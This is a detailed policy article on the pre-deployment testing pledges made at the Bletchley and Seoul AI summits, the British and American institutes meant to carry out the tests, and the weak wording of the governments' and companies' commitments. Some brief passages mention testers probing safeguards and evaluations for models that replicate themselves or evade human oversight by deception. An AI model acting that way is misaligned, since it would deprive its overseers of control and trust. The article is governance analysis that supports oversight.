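# Government pre-deployment testing pledges at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits

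## The two summits and the institutes that were to do the testing

The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit, held in South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024, were international meetings on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Both produced texts in which governments and AI companies addressed the testing of new AI models before release. Two new government bodies, one British and one American, were to carry out such tests.

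The summits' term for the models in question was "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use, and to some narrow AI systems whose capabilities could cause harm. In October 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) explained that in practice this mainly meant foundation models, which are huge neural networks with a design called the transformer. ChatGPT runs on one. The definition has no fixed threshold of size or skill.

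### What testing before release involves

Outside testers can use an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, called pre-deployment access. They give the model questions and tasks to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also try to get round its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse such requests.

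UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early plan, describes several kinds of test. An uplift study estimates how much more a person with bad intentions could do with the model than without it. An agent evaluation tests systems that make longer plans, work semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers, on the reasoning that a system able to act can do more harm than one that only answers. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, listed the focus areas for pre-deployment tests as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards.

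DualChem, a benchmark from October 2026, gives an idea of what the questions look like. The American company Scale AI built it in partnership with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions about processes that can yield something useful or harmful, such as protein synthesis. Scale tested about thirty frontier models on it. The best got roughly 67% right, and models mostly answered even the questions they had recognised as open to harmful use. The benchmark therefore measures both capability (whether the chemistry is correct) and safeguards (whether the model should have answered at all). Scale kept the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests, and high scores on those tests then mean little.

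A test like this can be run the same way before or after a model is released, but testing before release leaves time to act on the result.

techUK reported that the British institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish selected results, with restrictions on anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. The institute, which is not a regulator, intended its evaluations as early warnings rather than as a stamp of "safe" or "unsafe". *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with car testing in the United States. A federal agency crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, whereas the AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models.

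Developers also test their own models, a practice usually called red-teaming. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, described it as simulating attacks or misuse to learn how to prevent them. An in-house team has access to the model and knows how the company made it, but it works for the company that wants to sell the model. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British government team that grew into the UK institute, argued that without a neutral third party AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

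That third party does not have to be a government. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

### From early access to Seoul

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He also said that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety later that year. The Next Web noted a week later in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear exactly what the companies would share.

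The companies had promised this access to a new government taskforce that had £100 million in funding but, at first, hardly any specialists. In June, the department that housed it employed one frontier AI researcher. By 7 September, the taskforce's researchers had more than fifty years of experience between them, and it was describing the companies' promise as "deep model access". That day it was renamed from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

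On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments (public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such) from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included internal and external security testing of AI systems before release, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). WilmerHale listed the areas to test as misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cyber. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed to an accompanying White House document, which says that where the commitments mention particular systems, they mean generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. This excluded the models already on sale.

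On 27 October, days before the summit, seven frontier developers published their safety policies. They were the same seven that had made commitments to the White House, except that Google DeepMind took Google's place. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had also promised Britain, before Bletchley, access to their models ahead of release. Sunak had named all of these companies except Microsoft in June.

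About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met the companies and discussed testing. A week later, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, said that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person one.

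In April 2024 the UK and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding to work together on testing advanced models. That same month UK AISI ran an exercise covering cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards. It published headline results just before the Seoul summit, along with *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The models were publicly available, so this was external evaluation but not testing before release.

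The Seoul summit opened on 21 May with the UK and South Korea as co-chairs. Leaders met on the first day and ministers on the second.

### The texts and who stands behind them

It is easy to run the summit documents together, and people often do. They differ in who agreed to them and in what form.

| Text | Date | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, China among them, and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
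| Chair's statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | The UK as chair, naming ten countries (itself included), the EU and ten companies |
| Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, with others joining later |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU |

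The Bletchley Declaration is the broadest of the five and covers testing only in general terms. The countries gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including safety testing. The countries' own agenda included better evaluation metrics, testing tools, and more public-sector expertise.

The second document, a chair's statement, is the one that covers testing by outsiders before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives it in full. A chair's statement is the host's summary of a meeting, and participants do not sign it as they would a treaty. China was not among the countries named in the statement. The ten companies listed (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) were the firms from the White House commitments plus Mistral AI and xAI. The UK also issued a longer Chair's Summary of the whole summit, again as the host's own account.

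At Seoul, governments and companies issued separate texts. The Seoul Declaration came from the same ten countries and the EU that the UK had named in its testing statement six months before. In the declaration, published in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were promises made by companies alone. In the annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement and addressed cooperation between their institutes.

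Most of the wider Bletchley group joined the Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new, while Brazil, Ireland and China were missing. The ministers recognised an "increasing role" for governments in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models that were developed in their jurisdictions and could pose severe risks. Their examples of such risks were a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors towards chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight by deception or by replicating itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and to have proposals before the next summit in France.

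### The institutes and their changes of name

The UK announced its AI Safety Institute as its contribution to the testing plan at Bletchley. The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. Ministers presented its founding paper to Parliament that month. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. A year later, its staff wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that they had started with no playbook for what such an institute should be.

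On 14 February 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its careers material, UK AISI reports over 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and pre-deployment access to leading models.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the same week as the British launch. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the two launches among the summit's major tangible outcomes. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". The US institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.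 It reached agreements with individual companies only after the Seoul summit.

The US AI Safety Institute has since changed its name twice. MeriTalk dates the first change to 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main work stayed more or less the same: evaluating models, making voluntary agreements with companies and helping to write voluntary standards. Then in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By late October CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists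 its present tasks, which include assessing foreign systems and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to a report ABC News carried on 8 November 2026. The centre then had no permanent director, and Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published reports on how safely particular systems performed. Later in November it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that gives guidance on measuring uplift but does not report on a particular model.

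Other countries were also to have institutes or similar bodies. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders declared a shared ambition to develop an international network of these bodies, which would exchange evaluations, data sets, and information about models "as appropriate". The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. UK AISI has also continued to make bilateral arrangements, announcing two in 2026, with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May and with Germany in June.

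## What the Bletchley testing statement says

The chair's statement on safety testing is about 800 words long, and what the governments and companies promised depends on a few verbs. In the first sentence of the text published by the UK government, the participants "have recognised the importance of" bringing governments together with the AI developers in their countries to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that links to the statement, summarises it in one line, in which the participants "have agreed to collaborate". The statement does not contain the words "agree" or "commit".

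### The participants

The UK named the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A footnote extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers.

The industry list also has ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which is presumably why the UK government later put the number of companies that agreed to the tests at nine. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also lists nine, but it includes both Google names and omits xAI.

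China is absent from the statement, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese representatives took no part in the second day's talks. Those talks were for a small group of countries "with shared values", a British phrase quoted in Kinnard's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Associated Press, 2023).

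Many other Bletchley attendees are also missing from the testing statement. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides the host, and only nine of them appear in the statement. India, Brazil and Kenya are among those left out. The Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent were on the attendee list, as were Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Stability AI, which also build models, but none of these companies is in the statement.

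Some reporting at the time confused the testing statement with the much broader Declaration. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described an agreement among 27 governments to test models before and after release, and included China and India among the countries Britain had brought together for that purpose.

### The clauses

The table follows the order of the text. "Participants" means the governments and companies together.

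| Who | Verb | What | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the governments and companies | "have recognised the importance of" | Bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models | Developers "within their countries" |
| Participants | "announced a shared objective of" | Supporting public trust in AI safety | "initially" through more emphasis on testing and research |
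| Participants | "acknowledged" that it is "critical" | Rigorous assessment of new models' risks, before and after deployment | None, but no assessor either |
| Developers | "have responsibility to" | Devise and conduct safety testing, and find technical means of reducing risks | Through evaluations, transparency and "other appropriate measures" |
| Governments | "have a responsibility for" | The overall framework for AI in their countries, including standards | None |
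| Governments | "recognise their increasing role for" | Seeing that external evaluations of models developed in their countries take place | "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks" |
| Governments | "plan" | To invest in public-sector testing and safety research | "depending on their circumstances" |
| Governments | "will plan to" | Collaborate, and share results with countries where the model will be in use | "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately" |
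| Governments | "will plan to" | Develop best practices, research links, shared methods and shared standards | Standards "in due course" |
| United Kingdom | "has launched" | The AI Safety Institute | None |
| United Kingdom | "will partner with" | Other countries, to develop their testing capability | None |
| Participants | "will look to" | Expand cooperation to further countries | "as appropriate" for help to developing countries |

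The clause on external evaluations matters most for testing before release. The UK reports that the participants "acknowledged" certain points, one of which is that governments "recognise" a role. This is much weaker than a promise that each government will test every frontier model developed in its country before release.

The statement also leaves open who carries out the external evaluations. Governments are only to see that they happen, so a government could run the tests in its own institute or accept those of a private evaluator such as ARC Evals. Pinsent Masons went beyond this wording when it described government agencies in all ten countries and the EU as carrying out tests. The UK government did much the same in its longer Chair's Summary of the summit, which says the participants agreed to "state-led testing".

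In the statement, governments "plan" to invest in testing but "will plan" to share the results, so even the planning for sharing is in the future. A government that drew up a scheme for sharing results but never shared any would have met the literal wording. Probably nobody at Bletchley meant it so narrowly, but diplomats choose such wording carefully, and it gives governments a lot of discretion.

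The statement is firmer on timing. External tests "should be conducted before and after" deployment, though the sentence setting this out doesn't name who must run them. Near the end, the participants also point to the mutual benefit of working together on external evaluation before models go into use. They clearly had testing before release in mind, and a government that tested models only after release would fall short of the recommendation.

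The statement makes developers responsible mainly for their own testing. This responsibility applies to developers in general rather than specifically to the ten named firms, and the closest reference to outside access is the word "transparency".

The statement was a text that all the governments could accept, so it is hard to tell from it how much each thought it had taken on. Their separate comments help a little. In the UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo agreed with the principle that governments should develop the capability to test frontier systems, and announced a direct partnership between a Singaporean agency and the new British institute. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute and looked forward to exploring cooperation. France said it would draw on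 its existing testing programmes. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### What the statement leaves out

No sentence in the statement commits a company to handing over a model, and the word "access" does not appear. The statement names the companies once, in the opening sentence, and afterwards refers to them only as "participants" or as part of developers in general.

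Other British documents from the same day do mention such a promise. According to the Chair's Summary, companies "agreed that they would support" independent evaluation and testing of the next iteration of their models. The UK government also "welcomed commitments" from companies at the summit to work with its institute to allow testing before deployment, and with other countries' institutes, including the American one. Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models, and Kinnard listed OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection among those companies.

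So the companies very likely did promise something at Bletchley, but these descriptions of the promise are all Britain's, and none gives its terms. The press release quotes two company heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving it a model before release.

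The institute's founding paper, from the same month, makes the promise look even less settled. Leading companies had earlier pledged to give the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, priority access. In the paper, the UK government wrote that "we will seek" the same access for the institute, so that its researchers could carry out "unhindered safety evaluations". "Seek" is an odd verb for something the companies had already agreed to, and the government knew what had happened at the summit, because the paper cites its outcomes.

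The statement sets no deadline for giving testers access to a model and no minimum testing period. Giving a government institute one afternoon with a model would count as collaborating on testing, as would giving it three months. The statement also sets no threshold of size or capability for "next generation" models, so a developer releasing a modest upgrade could reasonably say that it belonged to the current generation. The Chair's Summary instead uses "next iteration", which might well include the upgrade. Axios noted at the time that it was not clear which models would be tested, or when.

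The statement also lists no tests, only broad areas: national security, the safety of the population, and significant harms to society. This omission is easier to defend than the others, because a fixed list might have locked in whatever tests existed at the time. The participants noted that good evaluation was a complex technical challenge, and in November 2023 the British institute had not yet built its evaluation process.

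Perhaps the largest gap concerns what happens after a test. If testers find a dangerous capability a week before a launch, the statement does not require the company to delay or the government to ask for a delay. In the founding paper, the UK government said that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. The government was still "developing processes" for companies to respond to the institute's findings and to act where governments saw potential risks.

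According to the Chair's Summary, participants also discussed going further. Some suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, which would create "gates" for it to pass before deployment. Several expected that the existing voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course. Another suggestion was that governments should test models much earlier, including early in training runs. The UK government classed these ideas as "more ambitious policies" for later sessions. The lack of a duty to delay deployment was therefore not an oversight, since participants had discussed a version of it and deferred it.

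The statement also sets no consequence for refusal. A company that refused a request for access would go against the spirit of the text and what the UK said it had heard from companies at the summit, but it would not break any particular sentence of the statement.

### Where a model is built and where people use it

Under the statement, the government of the country where a developer builds a model has the role of seeing that external evaluations happen. Countries where the model is used keep their existing responsibility to protect their own citizens, and they may receive the evaluation results.

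In a hypothetical case, a company in country A trains a model that it also intends to sell in country B, and both governments took part in the Bletchley session. A's government has the evaluating role before release. It can test the model itself, leave testing to a private evaluator, or bring in B's institute, because the clause allows for work with other governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". If the testers find that the model gives a novice real help in breaking into hospital networks, A's government "will plan" to share this with B, provided it can do so safely, securely and appropriately. That qualifier gives A's security services a reason to withhold the finding if they want to.

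The statement gives B no right to examine the model before release or to see A's results. B keeps its existing powers, because the evaluation clause is "without prejudice to" the responsibilities of governments where models are in use. It can still test the model once it is on sale, or restrict it under its own law. If A never arranges an evaluation, B is in about the same position as it would be without the statement.

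It matters much more whether A, the developer's country, was at the session than whether B, a country where the model will be used, was there. The sharing clause covers other countries where the model will be in use, not only those named, so Kenya could receive A's results just as Japan could. But if the developer is in China, the statement gives no participating government the role of seeing that an evaluation takes place, and B has to rely on its own powers.

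The rule makes sense in some ways, because the government where a developer is based has the most legal power over it, and a company would rather deal with one set of testers than with eleven. But of the ten companies named in the statement, eight are based in the United States, Mistral AI is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Going by those companies, the job of evaluating fell mostly to the United States, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had nothing to evaluate. The statement also doesn't define "developed within their countries", although a company may have its head office in one country, its researchers in a second and its data centre in a third.

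This was awkward for Britain, which had the institute while the Americans had most of the models. The British press release omits the geographic limit and says that governments have a role in seeing that external testing of frontier models occurs. The institute's practice did not reflect the limit either. In February 2024, UK AISI explained that it chose models to evaluate based on the estimated risk of harmful capabilities, judged from inputs such as the computing power used in training, and on how accessible the model was likely to be. It did not list country of origin as a criterion. To test an American model before release, the institute would need either the developer's voluntary cooperation or an arrangement with the US government. The statement encourages both but does not guarantee either.

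### The British undertaking

Britain's part of the statement is more specific than the rest. It says that the UK "has launched" its institute, whose first milestone is to be ready for the models due in 2024. In his speech, Sunak went slightly further, saying the institute would work to be ready to assess those models "before they are deployed". The UK government also committed to maintaining the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much.

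Britain promised only to be ready to test models. It could build an excellent evaluation process and fully meet its milestone, yet still have no unreleased model to test, because access depended on the companies.

By February 2024 UK AISI had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, but it did not yet have the capacity to evaluate every released model. The institute described the summit's outcome fairly carefully. It said that countries and leading companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on testing, and that it was now putting that principle into practice.

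## What the Seoul commitments say

The companies at Seoul used firmer verbs than the participants at Bletchley. Most of their promises follow the words "They will", and one contains the verb "commit", which does not appear in the Bletchley testing statement. But the companies promised to manage the risks of their own models, with only a small role for governments.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, has the full text. The text has a preamble, eight numbered commitments in three groups called "outcomes", and a few definitions. The companies called the commitments voluntary. They promised to show how they had met them by publishing a safety framework, which is a company's policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it will do if they are reached. The deadline was the next summit,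 held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

### The companies that signed

Sixteen companies agreed to the text on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the list was extended on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named the four companies added. The table sorts all twenty by headquarters because the commitments define a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its head office.

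| Headquarters | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

All the companies from the Bletchley testing statement signed the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, ministers said the sixteen signatories represented the most significant AI companies in the world. That was an overstatement, since Alibaba and Tencent, which had both attended Bletchley, did not sign. Neither did DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose app had caused Nvidia's share price to fall shortly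 before Nvidia joined the commitments.

In the commitments, "model" refers only to frontier models, so a signatory whose models are less capable than the leading ones could argue that very little of the text applies to it. A model that counts as frontier at its release may also no longer count a year later, as more capable models are released.

### Risks, thresholds and the promise to stop

Five of the eight commitments come under the first outcome, which concerns how companies identify, assess and manage risks.

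In commitment I, companies promise to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, always before deployment and, when "appropriate", before and during training. The assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards protect against foreseeable misuse. The text does not define "deploy", so a company could read it as excluding use of a new model by its own staff.

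Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them. It then assesses whether a model has crossed those thresholds and monitors how close the model is to crossing them. The company should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The text doesn't list severe risks, so each company also decides which risks count as severe.

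The commitments' definitions let a company base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or something else, as long as the company or others can assess whether the model has crossed it. These measures differ a good deal. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold by what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate.

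Most companies based their thresholds on capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for cyberattacks from the companies' frameworks. Magic, a Californian start-up, sets one of its thresholds at a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find previously unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. The Emirati company G42 has a looser one, the automation of powerful cyber operations "in a way that could cause critical damage". An outsider could at least try to measure Magic's threshold, but commitment II allows both.

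A month after the Seoul summit, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) doubted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that capability thresholds would keep risk at an acceptable level. A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability of disaster, but on its own it gives no estimate of how many people would try to misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

Commitment III requires companies to describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

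Commitment IV contains the strongest promise. Companies will set out the process they "intend to follow" if a model reaches a risk threshold, and they will continue only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no mitigation can reduce the risk enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus, and tests suggest its new model does this. The company adds filters and retrains the model to refuse such requests. If it then judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold, it can release the model. If it cannot get the risk below the threshold, it must not release the model and must stop developing it.

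*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure. However, each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own assessments and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The preamble also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. A company about to cross a threshold could therefore raise it, publish its reasons and still comply. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the summit's scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said in the British announcement that regulation would have to accompany it.

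Commitment V is a promise to keep investing in all of this and to contribute to best practice and international standards.

### Accountability and transparency

The second outcome is about accountability, but its only commitment, VI, concerns companies' internal arrangements. Companies pledge to follow the first five commitments and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do so. The commitments name no outside body that could hear a complaint or impose a penalty.

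Under the third outcome, companies promise in commitment VII to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six commitments. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In the second case, the company alone weighs its commercial interest against the public's. It should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors". The companies did not define this term beyond saying that it includes home governments or a body they appoint.

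In commitment VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. A company could meet this commitment by saying that no outsiders take part.

In the preamble, the companies affirm their commitment to a separate list of "current best practices". The list includes internal and external red-teaming, protection against insider threats, rewards for third parties who report vulnerabilities, and public reports on what models can and cannot do.

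Many of the commitments mix something visible from outside with something that is not:

| Part | An outsider can check | Only someone inside can check | The company judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Whether it published a framework by the Paris summit | Whether it follows the best practices on security | Whether to change its approach |
| I. Risk assessment | Little, unless the company publishes results | Whether it assessed a model before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and whose results to consider |
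| II. Thresholds | Whether the framework has thresholds, reasons and examples | How close a model is to a threshold | Where the thresholds lie |
| III. Mitigations | Whether the framework describes them | Whether they are in place | Which ones to use |
| IV. Stopping | Whether the framework sets out a process | Whether staff followed it | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V. Investment | Contributions to public standards | Spending and staff time | How much is enough |
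| VI. Accountability | Little, unless the company publishes its structure | Whether the roles and resources exist | Which resources are "sufficient" |
| VII. Transparency | Whether it publishes anything on implementation | What it held back | Whether an exception applies |
| VIII. Outside involvement | Whether it gives an explanation | Whether the explanation is accurate | Whether to involve anyone |

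The item in the first row is the only one with a date and the easiest to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the twenty signatories had no published framework in November 2025. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because if a company never cancels a model, outsiders cannot tell whether every model was safe enough or the company was lenient with itself.

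### The part left to governments

Governments appear in four of the eight commitments. Under I, companies should consider the results of evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include home governments, independent third parties and other bodies that governments consider suitable. Under II, companies should take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including home governments, again "as appropriate". Under VII, they should share unpublished details with governments, and under VIII they explain how governments are involved, if at all. The first three of these provisions use "should", while the companies' main duties use "will".

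The Seoul commitments contain no promise to give a government access to a model before release. The word "access" does not appear, and "unreleased" appears twice, both times in a passage about protecting model weights.

The nearest thing to a promise of government testing before release is the external red-teaming in the preamble. This requires a company to let outsiders test its models, but they can be private contractors, and the testing can happen after release. The "more detailed information" in commitment VII need not include access to the model, since a company could satisfy that clause by sending its government a confidential report. A company could therefore refuse its home government's request to test an unreleased model without breaking any of the Seoul commitments.

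Under the headquarters rule, Britain was not the home government of any signatory, because Google DeepMind was covered as part of Google, which is headquartered in California. UK AISI could still qualify as a third-party evaluator, a trusted actor, or a body that the American government considered suitable, but the commitments gave it no role in its own right.

### Information before and during training

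Commitments I and VII become more demanding if one reads them together. Companies should assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and should share what they cannot publish with trusted actors. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what this could mean in practice. He listed eight kinds of information that a company could give to the public or its home government before a large training run:

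- the expected start and end dates
- the amount of computing it expects to use
- a description of the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains
- the capabilities it expects, and whether they will come near a threshold
- how it will monitor the model during training
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them and what powers them
- its physical, personnel and cyber security measures
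- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks or months

The last item and the dates matter most for testing before release. An institute that knows when training will end can have staff and tests ready. Previously, governments had learned of a new model from the company's blog post. Publishing the evaluators' names and schedule in advance would also let outsiders check later whether they got the time the company had promised.

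Belfield also wanted governments to compare the items with one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company plans a very large training run but predicts a model with only modest capabilities, its government has reason to ask questions.

He considered three objections, including burden and security. He answered the complaint that reporting would be a burden by saying that companies already have this information, because they cannot plan a training run without it. To protect security, he suggested publishing a short assurance and giving the details only to governments. For example, a company might state publicly that its data centre is secure enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government exactly which protections it has.

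Commercial secrecy is the harder objection. Dates and computing budgets could reveal a company's costs and release plans to its competitors, and details of training data could help copyright holders sue it. For most of these items, Belfield concluded that the costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another". That is fair, but commitment VII leaves that judgment to the company. A less cooperative company could withhold most of the items on his list from the public and still claim to have followed the text.

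### What the governments agreed among themselves

The governments' own promises at Seoul are in separate documents. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders expressed a "shared intent" to make their testing methods compatible, but did not oblige themselves to do so. Under the statement, they "may" also exchange evaluations and information about models, monitor safety incidents, and set up common technical resources.

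The leaders praised institutes that work on research, testing or guidance for "commercially and publicly available AI systems". They may have chosen this phrase to exclude military systems, but it fits models already on sale better than models still in development. The next day, the ministers used almost the same phrase for the risk frameworks that governments should establish. They also planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to work together on testing guidelines, according to the text published by the Australian government. The Bletchley testing statement had specified whether external evaluations should come before or after release, but neither the leaders nor the ministers did so in Seoul.

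The most ambitious part of the Ministerial Statement was the plan for companies to set thresholds for their own models and for governments to identify shared ones. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, said that companies would establish the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out where risks become severe.

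The release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers said more cautiously that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so even complete success would have produced only proposals.

China took part in the ministers' discussions but, as MLex (2024) noted, did not join the agreements. Any shared thresholds would therefore have lacked the Chinese government's endorsement, even though a Chinese company had promised the day before to set its own thresholds.

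### What became of the thresholds plan

Some preparatory work took place in September and October 2024, when Schuett and colleagues, who included staff of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 166 experts about thresholds. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the survey was biased, because they never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea and may have implied that they were.

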